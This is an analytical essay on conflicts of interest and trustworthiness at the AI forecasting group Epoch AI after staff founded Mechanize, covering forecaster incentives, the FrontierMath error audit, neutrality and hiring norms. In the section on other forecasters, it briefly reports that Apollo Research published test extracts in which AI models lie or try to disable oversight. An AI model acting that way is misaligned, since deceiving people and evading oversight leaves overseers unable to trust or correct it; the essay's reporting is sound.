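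Epoch AI also owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies. It describes them as part of a diversified portfolio and says that gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". This is a sensible hedge, because Epoch would probably have more to do if AI boomed. But its charts can influence investors. If Epoch owned $1 million of these shares and a favourable report raised their price by 1%, it would gain $10,000, which is too little to justify risking its reputation. Epoch does not publish the size of its holdings, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it could actually gain.

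Epoch's larger incentive is to make AI seem important, because that attracts clients and donors. Frightening and exciting forecasts can both do this, while a forecast that AI will stall is worse for business.

### Unequal returns to optimism

After the Mechanize launch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that AI optimists could easily find ways to make money that depended on their not changing their minds. The commenter thought this imbalance was "epistemically toxic", meaning it harms a community's ability to find out what is true, even if the optimists are honest.

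People who think AI will be safe and profitable can start a company or buy shares and make money if they are right, but people who think AI will kill everyone have no good way to profit from their forecast. A bet on extinction can benefit them only if the other side pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Few people would lend a pessimist millions of dollars on those terms.

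This could skew a field of entirely sincere forecasters. Suppose that 100 people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that half of them say 5% and half say 15%. The average is 10%. Twenty people from the 5% group then start companies, and their success gives each of them ten times as large an audience as an ordinary researcher. Weighted by audience, the average estimate that the public hears is

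(200 × 5% + 30 × 5% + 50 × 15%) / 280 ≈ 6.8%.

Nobody has lied or changed their mind. The average among the 80 people who stayed in research has risen to about 11.3%, so a government that consulted only them would get a figure that was slightly too high.

The gap could widen as new evidence arrives. If a study suggests that 15% was right all along, a researcher can quickly revise an estimate, but a founder who does so may have to explain it to employees and investors, or give up very valuable shares. The founder might naturally look harder for mistakes in that study than in one that supported the company's plans.

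But the commenter leaves out the money available to pessimists. Safety-minded donors pay many people to study AI risk, and someone in such a job who concludes that the risk is tiny may have to find other work. These salaries are usually much smaller than what a founder's shares could be worth. Epoch's first jobs paid up to $80,000, while a 10% stake in Mechanize would have been worth $50 million at its April 2026 valuation. Still, a modest salary that someone depends on can be as hard to give up as shares that might become valuable.

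"Optimism" can also mean believing that AI will be safe or that it will arrive soon, and a company may benefit from one belief but not the other. Mechanize benefits if customers and employees think automation is safe, and if AI needs years of specially built training material. If larger models alone could automate all office work by 2027, customers would need few of the company's environments. The founders' long timelines therefore suited their business, even though people usually accuse AI companies of exaggerating how soon powerful AI will arrive.

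### What the founders thought before Mechanize

Barnett, one of the founders, expressed doubts about AI risk long before Mechanize launched, which suggests that the prospect of running the company did not change his mind. According to his defender, he began arguing publicly against slowing AI about two and a half years before the launch, in around autumn 2022. In September 2023, nineteen months before the launch, he argued against an indefinite pause in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

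The evidence from before the launch is weaker for Erdil and Besiroglu. Their 2023 review of explosive growth was about whether AI would transform the economy, not whether it would kill anyone. Tao Lin remembered all three being open to acceleration for years, but he wrote this after the launch. Erdil's recorded debate with Barnett came out only a few weeks before the launch, when they may already have been planning the company. The early evidence is weakest for Besiroglu, who had the most influence over what Epoch told donors.

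Early statements make a sudden, convenient change of view unlikely, at least for Barnett, but they cannot rule out a slower effect of money. Everyone who worked on AI in 2022 knew that the industry paid well, and someone could have leaned towards a lucrative opinion without a particular company in mind. The dates also don't remove the problem in the example of the 100 forecasters, because the optimists there also held their views before they started companies.

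The dates also cannot show how the founders have treated evidence since April 2025. Barnett still thought the risk was very low in January 2026, as one would expect whether he had weighed the evidence fairly or become attached to his company. Seeing whether the founders revise forecasts that turn out badly would be more informative. Erdil could now explain how much the rapid growth of Nvidia's revenue, his own yardstick for automation, has changed his estimate of about twenty years, and why.

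### Investors who took part in the debate

Dwarkesh Patel invested in Mechanize and interviewed two of its founders on his podcast. One forum user noticed his name among the company's backers and did not know whether he had disclosed the investment in the episode. Patel asked his guests difficult questions, but a long interview on a popular podcast still helps a new company find employees and customers, so listeners had a reason to want to know about his investment.

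Marcus Abramovitch invested early in Mechanize and later worked for it. He comments regularly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he has defended the investment as a good one. In a discussion of his views on AI, he acknowledged that he could not prove he was unbiased. He describes his timelines as medium and his estimate of the chance of doom as fairly low, but he still considers AI risk one of the most important problems to work on.

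Abramovitch says he donated about $450,000 to animal welfare over five months and would have given less without his stake in Mechanize. He still has a conflict of interest. A shareholder who wants money to help animals has as much reason to hope his shares go up as one who wants to spend it on himself, and may find it easier to feel good about wanting the money.

### Other forecasters who went into business

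Several other people have moved from forecasting AI, or from running a forecasting organisation, to selling something related to it.

| Who | Forecasting work | What they sell | What helps the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's founders | Full automation of remote work in about twenty years, with a low risk to humanity | Training environments and tests | Demand for specially built training material |
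| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Human-level AI plausible by 2027, followed by superintelligence | Investment management | A rise in the value of the fund's AI investments |
| Dan Schwarz | Helped run Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AI tools for research and forecasting | Customers' trust in AI research |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Rapid growth in training compute | Safety tests and research | Concern that AI models might deceive people |

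Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and started an investment fund with the same name. By the summer of 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. Its backers included Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, all of whom also invested in Mechanize. Aschenbrenner is the best example of how someone can make money from AI without playing down its dangers. His essay warned about superintelligence and also predicted enormous spending on chips and electricity, which an investor can profit from whether or not AI turns out to be safe.

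Running a fund can also make a forecaster more careful, because the fund loses money if its bets are wrong. This incentive applies mainly to the part of the forecast that affects share prices over the next few years. Aschenbrenner will not learn from the market in time whether superintelligence can be controlled. Once he has bought shares, he also gains if his writing persuades other people to buy them.

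Schwarz was chief technology officer of Metaculus before he co-founded FutureSearch. The company contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, including estimates of OpenAI's revenue and of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. FutureSearch's forecasters expected that milestone several years later than it occurs in the scenario, even though a business that sells AI tools has reason to make AI sound capable. Its customers can also compare many of its forecasts with events within months, much sooner than anyone can check a twenty-year forecast.

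Hobbhahn, who helped measure the growth of training compute at Epoch before founding Apollo Research, has the opposite incentive to Mechanize's founders. Donors and AI companies have more reason to pay for Apollo's tests if they think scheming is a serious danger. Apollo also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Critics who discount Barnett's optimism because he profits from it may have a similar reason to discount Hobbhahn's alarm, though far less money is probably involved. Apollo has published extracts from its tests in which models lie or try to disable oversight, so readers who suspect it of exaggerating can examine some of the behaviour themselves.

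## What it means to trust a forecasting group

Suppose Epoch publishes a chart of the computing power used to train the largest AI models, with a trend line extended to 2030. A government adviser who wants to use it should ask whether the chart's estimates are right and whether it makes sense to extend the line that far. The adviser should also ask whether Epoch has disclosed what it knows and who paid for the work. Someone who gave Epoch information for the chart might worry about what its staff will later do with what they learned.

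These are questions about data, judgement, candour and later conduct, and a group can do well on one and badly on another. Readers who doubted all of Epoch's work after the Mechanize launch were treating them as one question. The launch is mostly evidence about later conduct. It is also a reason to look more closely at how Epoch had described itself and at the founders' judgement, since they now profit if customers believe their forecasts. It has almost no bearing on the data, because it did not change the accuracy of estimates Epoch had already made, such as that of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

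### Checking the data

Epoch gives away much of its data, so anyone can compare an entry with the developer's own documents. Other researchers can rerun its published code, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with the Chinchilla correction. FrontierMath is much harder to check because its problems have to stay secret to be useful, and Epoch has made only twelve of them public.

The biggest known failure in Epoch's data was in that secret material. When Epoch released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put known uncorrected errors at only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. On May 11, 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags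 over the following month, the final count was 42%, six times the original estimate.

According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the audit corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. The early estimate is unlikely to have been low because of bad luck in choosing which problems to check. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of 20 will contain about eight faulty ones on average, with about a one in 500 chance of two or fewer. More likely, the errors were hard for human reviewers to see.

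A faulty problem usually makes a model look worse than it is, because the grader rejects a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version of the three easier tiers. If a third of those problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score was about 67%, and the model had solved three quarters of the sound problems. If all 128 were impossible, the highest possible score was 57%, and the model had solved 87% of the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a weekly newsletter, reported that the corrected test ranked models in a similar order but gave them all higher scores. The old version was therefore a fair way to compare models' ability at mathematics, though it was a poor measure of how good each one was.

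Epoch found these errors, published the count and kept the old version available. That is good evidence of honesty, though it doesn't excuse the weak initial checking. OpenAI, which funded the test, was the only outside company that had access to the test questions, so nobody without a stake in the scores could have done the same audit.

Before that, Epoch had been fixing errors one at a time. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found that it had wrongly denied several models credit on two problems, and it updated their scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of the 20 problems Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, but only 18% of those OpenAI had access to. Epoch saw no sign in these results that the model was overfitted to the problems OpenAI had.

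But the gap appeared suspiciously often. GPT-5 Pro had earlier done better on the withheld problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 55% on them and 25% on the others, though Epoch says this last difference is not statistically significant. Three models from one developer are hardly independent evidence, but the withheld problems may be easier, or fewer of them may have been faulty. Either could hide a modest advantage from having seen the other problems. Now that Epoch has corrected the test, it could repeat the comparison on sound problems only.

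Outsiders can also run a public test themselves, though a different score does not prove that someone made a mistake. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch study of how much the set-up affects scores. On a coding benchmark, changing the software that gives a model its tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points. On a science benchmark, one open model scored about 80% through some hosting companies and less than 40% through others. A commenter on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was exasperated that OpenAI reported 32% for a model that Epoch put at 11%. Epoch publishes its prompt, limits and code, so readers can look for the cause of such a gap.

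Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark needs less trust. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires a model to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so anyone can rerun the check without relying on Epoch. Each model gets the same $300 budget per problem, and the results include the failures, which companies often leave out when they announce that AI has solved something. The benchmark still involves some judgement, since Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty.

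In March 2026 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, named seven groups whose work overlaps substantially with Epoch's, including METR, the AI Index and Artificial Analysis, and said he would welcome more. Agreement among these groups is weaker evidence when they share sources. The AI Index has published joint work with Epoch, METR hired Epoch to help build a benchmark, and another group on You's list, the AI Futures Project, used Epoch's data for *AI 2027*. If Epoch had overestimated the growth of computing power, some of the others could have repeated the mistake.

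### Checking the judgement

A sensible forecaster can go wrong because of bad measurements. *Less than 70 percent* estimated that the models of the day could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts. It assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% of the benchmark that was sound but probably beyond the models. In fact, 42% of the problems were faulty, so errors alone could account for the whole unsolved 30%. The analysis therefore gave no good reason to think that any sound problem was out of reach, although its reasoning was careful and it had allowed for more errors than Epoch knew about at the time.

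The best way to judge a forecaster is to compare many forecasts with what happened. Someone who gives 50 events an 80% chance of happening within a year should see about 40 happen. If only 30 do, the forecaster was almost certainly overconfident. A single forecast about 2045 cannot be scored this way for a long time, so it helps when a forecaster like Erdil names something to watch in the meantime, such as Nvidia's revenue.

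Epoch publishes its more opinionated essays in a separate series, Gradient Updates, and tells readers that they represent their authors' views. A reader can therefore use Epoch's figures for chip sales and ignore an essay about what those sales mean. But the rest of Epoch's work still involves judgement, such as deciding which models count as notable and how to estimate the training compute of a model whose developer has revealed nothing.

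Chris Leong, a persistent critic of Mechanize, makes a similar distinction. In February 2026 he wrote that some employees' poor judgement made him trust the more subjective parts of Epoch's research less, though Epoch was still his usual source in many cases. Another forum user asked which mistakes Epoch had made, leaving Mechanize aside. Leong answered that some of its analysis had been weak, but that he had no time to find his old comments. His doubt may be reasonable, but readers can't check it without specific examples.

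The launch is a reason to reread what the three founders wrote on subjects in which they now have a commercial interest. Their essay on the value of broad automation came out shortly before they founded the company, and its argument deserves closer scrutiny than a table of chip prices. The launch is very weak evidence about the judgement of colleagues who stayed at the forecasting group.

### Whether Epoch is neutral

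Epoch AI's claim to be neutral on whether advancing AI is good applies only to the positions it takes as an organisation. The claim does not cover the opinions of its staff, who disagree with one another, or the effects of its projects on how fast AI advances.

A true statement can still favour one side in an argument. Epoch AI describes how it might advise on a law that applies to models above a certain amount of computing power. It might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and point out that the threshold must rise if the law is to stay limited to a few of them. That is correct and recommends nothing, but someone worried about dangerous models could say just as correctly that a higher threshold lets more capable models escape the law. To be neutral in practice, Epoch would have to mention both points.

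The obvious reason to doubt Epoch AI is that its director, Sevilla, now chief executive, has said publicly that he supports faster AI development, and he influences which projects go ahead and who gets hired. But he does not have sole control. *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, Epoch's staff page, lists him on a board with Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who both studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is a research adviser. These people would have good reason to object if Epoch began to slant its findings in favour of faster AI.

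Epoch's publications are better evidence of whether to trust it than its leaders' beliefs are. In April 2025, it reported a score for o3 far below OpenAI's own. The 2026 audit raised scores, which made AI look more capable. Together, these results don't fit a consistent bias for or against AI. A stricter check would be to remove the names from 40 Epoch reports and ask readers to guess whether each author wants AI to go faster or slower. Random guessing would give about 20 right answers. If readers got 30 right, the authors' opinions would probably be showing in their work. The check would still miss any bias in the choice of subjects.

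In the comments on *Announcing Epoch*, its 2022 founding post, Epoch acknowledged that it had sometimes held material back to avoid drawing attention to a subject. This may have been wise, but it is hard to reconcile with neutrality, because a group that withholds a finding that might excite people about bigger models has judged such excitement harmful. By 2025 Sevilla was describing a commitment to always share what the data show. If Epoch had dropped its old practice, it should have told the donors who might have valued it; if not, readers should know roughly how often it withholds material and why.

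Some comparable organisations have stricter written rules on conflicts of interest than Epoch. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out payment that depends on the result of a test, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates. It also bars people with certain conflicts from the work. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Transformer, a news site that covers AI, forbids staff to own shares in companies they cover or in funds focused on AI. Epoch itself owns AI shares and discloses this to readers.

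A rule keeping people with conflicts of interest out of the work would have been useful in April 2025. Epoch published its o3 result the day after Mechanize launched, when Besiroglu was still Epoch's associate director and had just announced a company that would sell to AI developers. The result was unwelcome to a possible customer, so it hardly looks like a favour, but without a published rule, readers had to work that out for themselves.

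### Leong's argument about a shared good

The most detailed argument about later conduct appeared the day after the launch in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he has kept since 2019. Leong called the founders' move "a massive burning of the commons". A commons is a shared resource, such as a pasture, that any user can spoil. Leong meant the willingness of people who worry about AI to talk openly with forecasters who don't worry about it.

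He argued that forecasting groups need staff with different opinions because a group that agrees about everything will miss its own mistakes. These groups also learn a lot from talking to outsiders. For example, a safety researcher might tell Epoch which abilities current models lack or which experiments worked surprisingly well. The researcher benefits from better public forecasts, but only if the listener doesn't use the information to build AI faster. After three people from one group start an automation company, other researchers may share less with every forecasting group, including those whose staff would never do this.

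A small change in trust could have a large effect. Suppose a researcher thinks a misused conversation would do 20 times as much harm as a normal one does good. Talking is then worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below about 5%. If the Mechanize launch raised the researcher's estimate of that chance from 2% to 6%, the researcher would stop talking, even though misuse was still very unlikely.

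Another forum user asked Leong what misuse had occurred. The user pointed out that former OpenAI employees have also made that company more guarded by speaking out about it, and that people worried about AI do not usually call that a misuse of what the employees learned. Leong replied that the Mechanize founders were recklessly accelerating AI. The user said that this was the real complaint and that talk of a damaged commons obscured it.

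The user was right that the word "misuse" assumes the founders were doing harm. But Leong's point about trust can hold without that assumption. Researchers who fear faster AI will become more guarded after the launch whether or not their fear is justified, and whether or not the founders used anything they had heard in confidence. The loss to forecasting would be the same. It would be a side effect of the founders' choice, and they could reasonably have thought it worth accepting if they expected automation to do enormous good.

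It is unclear whether the loss happened. No researcher has publicly described withholding something from Epoch because of Mechanize, but people who share less seldom announce it. A survey could compare what researchers would have told Epoch in 2024 with what they would tell it now. AI companies can protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements, but Leong's argument is mainly about informal conversations between researchers, which usually have no such protection.

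Leong's prediction about money is easier to test, and for Epoch as a whole it was wrong. He expected Epoch to find it harder to raise funds from people concerned about AI risk. Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, later made its biggest grant to Epoch so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on AI risk, gave $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Gifts from individuals fell. Epoch lists $1.2 million from three people in January 2025, but only one individual gift since the launch, for $100,000. With so few donors, the fall could be chance, and it is much smaller than the new grants.

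### The hiring dilemma

Leong concluded that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. He wrote that a job gives someone skills, contacts and a reputation, so an employer should consider how that person might use them after leaving. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this would undermine the diversity Leong wanted. Bouchard said Epoch could accept that people with different views will act on them, or it could hire only people who expect powerful AI soon and think it dangerous, which would bias its forecasts, and asked whether there was a third option.

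Suppose five forecasters give median dates of 2030, 2032, 2036, 2045 and 2060 for AI that can do all remote work. The group's median is 2036. If the group had refused to hire the last two because people who think AI is far off might see little harm in speeding it up, that choice would have biased its median four years earlier, to 2032. The range would also shrink from thirty years to six, so the group would look much more certain without having learned anything.

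David Mathers, another participant, answered that the two traits need not go together, because some people expect AI to take a long time and still think it very dangerous. He was unsure about the timing and thought the risk of extinction low, but he considered even a 1 in 1,000 chance very bad. Suppose only the forecaster in the example who says 2060 would start an automation company. Without that person, the median is 2034. If the group then hires someone who also says 2060 but would not speed AI up, the median returns to 2036.

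Screening forecasters by their conduct distorts a forecast more when that conduct follows closely from the belief being forecast. Conduct is fairly loosely tied to beliefs about when AI will advance, but much more closely tied to beliefs about risk, because someone who thinks AI is safe has less reason to avoid speeding it up. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the group turns away the two least worried, its median doubles from 10% to 20%. Screening would therefore do more damage at a group that estimates the risk of catastrophe than at one like Epoch, which mostly measures trends.

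An Epoch employee replied on the forum that Leong's approach would create an intellectual bubble, and that AI safety would suffer if it relied only on forecasts from committed advocates. Leong agreed that extra screening could have bad side effects, but he distinguished between listening to forecasters and empowering them. He thought everyone should pay attention to the best forecasts, whoever makes them, but that employers and funders may also consider what their support will lead to. This distinction is more useful to people who read forecasts than to Epoch, which has to hire the people who make them.

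In his June 2025 essay, Sevilla in effect accepts the first half of the dilemma, since he welcomes staff with different beliefs and expects some of them to leave and act on those beliefs. This protects the range of opinion inside Epoch but doesn't reassure a researcher who is deciding how much to tell its staff.

### Proposed ways out

Leong's third option was to hire people regardless of their beliefs, as long as they accept strict norms of behaviour. He answered Bouchard with a text from ChatGPT that he said he had read in full and endorsed. It compared forecasters to journalists, who disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from the people they cover. Bouchard replied that a weak norm against starting AI companies would not stop anyone, while a strong one would drive away the independent thinkers the group needed.

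The comparison with journalists supports a weaker norm than Leong wanted. Transformer's rules cover conflicts of interest that arise while someone works there, and a journalist who later joins an AI company may disappoint colleagues without having taken a bribe. A forecasting group could ask staff to disclose serious plans to start a company, stop working on related subjects and keep unpublished information private. These rules would not have prevented the founding of Mechanize, and they would not screen people by belief, since someone who wants to automate the whole economy could accept them.

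Contracts could go further, but the law limits them. California refuses to enforce most agreements not to compete with a former employer, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed elsewhere. Epoch advertises its jobs as fully remote, so the rules would vary by employee. Spain allows such agreements for up to two years for technical staff, if the employer pays adequate compensation and has a real business interest to protect. Epoch would have trouble showing that interest, because it didn't sell training environments and Mechanize was hardly its competitor.

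Confidentiality agreements are easier to enforce, and in most places an employer can ask for them. They would cover a document or figure that a source gave Epoch in confidence. But someone who signed one would still know which problems are worth working on, and an outsider could rarely prove that a general impression from several years of conversations had led to a product.

A paid cooling-off period would delay the use of such impressions. Paying three people $200,000 a year to stay out of AI companies for six months would cost $300,000, or about 3.5% of the $8.5 million grant that Epoch received in the month of the launch. The benefit depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a secret about the size of a company's largest model loses much of its value in six months, whereas an insight about how to train models to work independently may stay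 useful for longer. If the rough estimate that Mechanize brought AI forward by a few days in total is right, delaying the company by six months would have made almost no difference to the pace of AI. The case for a cooling-off period would therefore have to be that it reassured sources.

Funders could make any of these measures a condition of a grant. Coefficient Giving would be in a strong position to do so, because it has given about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists an amount. That share is also a reason for restraint, because a donor that large can influence a group's research without meaning to, as staff may guess which findings it would prefer. Conditions about disclosure and confidential information would do little harm, but a condition about what staff may believe, or what kind of company they may join, would make it harder for Epoch to claim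 neutrality.

A group could also separate forecasting from access to secrets. In the example of the five forecasters, it could employ the three with earlier dates and ask the other two for forecasts as outsiders, without telling them anything confidential. The published median would still be 2036. The outsiders would know less, so their forecasts might be worse, and the group would have to avoid giving them less weight for that reason alone. It could at least publish each forecast separately so readers could see the disagreement.

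Leong later wrote, in February 2026, that he was surprised nobody seemed to have tried to fund a competitor to Epoch. He wanted one that people could trust with findings that might help AI developers as well as the public. He did not think its staff needed to share the same views, only a proper sense of responsibility. You's list of overlapping groups was a reply to this post, and it shows that readers already have other sources of data and forecasts. But employees of those groups can also leave to start companies, so the list does not show that any of them has solved the problem Leong described.

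The kind of rival he wanted would have to keep more of its work secret, which would reassure its sources but make its data harder for readers to check. FrontierMath shows the risk, since more than a hundred of its hidden problems contained errors for over a year. Epoch could publish whatever is safe to publish, while the rival handled sensitive material for a few governments and researchers. Outsiders would then need some way to test the rival's accuracy, perhaps through independent reviewers who see a random sample of its findings.

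Epoch has changed some of its rules since 2025, mostly those on funding and access. Neither Sevilla's essay nor Epoch's current funding policy includes a cooling-off period or any other rule about what staff may do after they leave. Its employment contracts may well contain confidentiality terms. If they do, Epoch could publish those terms with little trouble, and a cautious researcher could then see how they protect a conversation with its staff.
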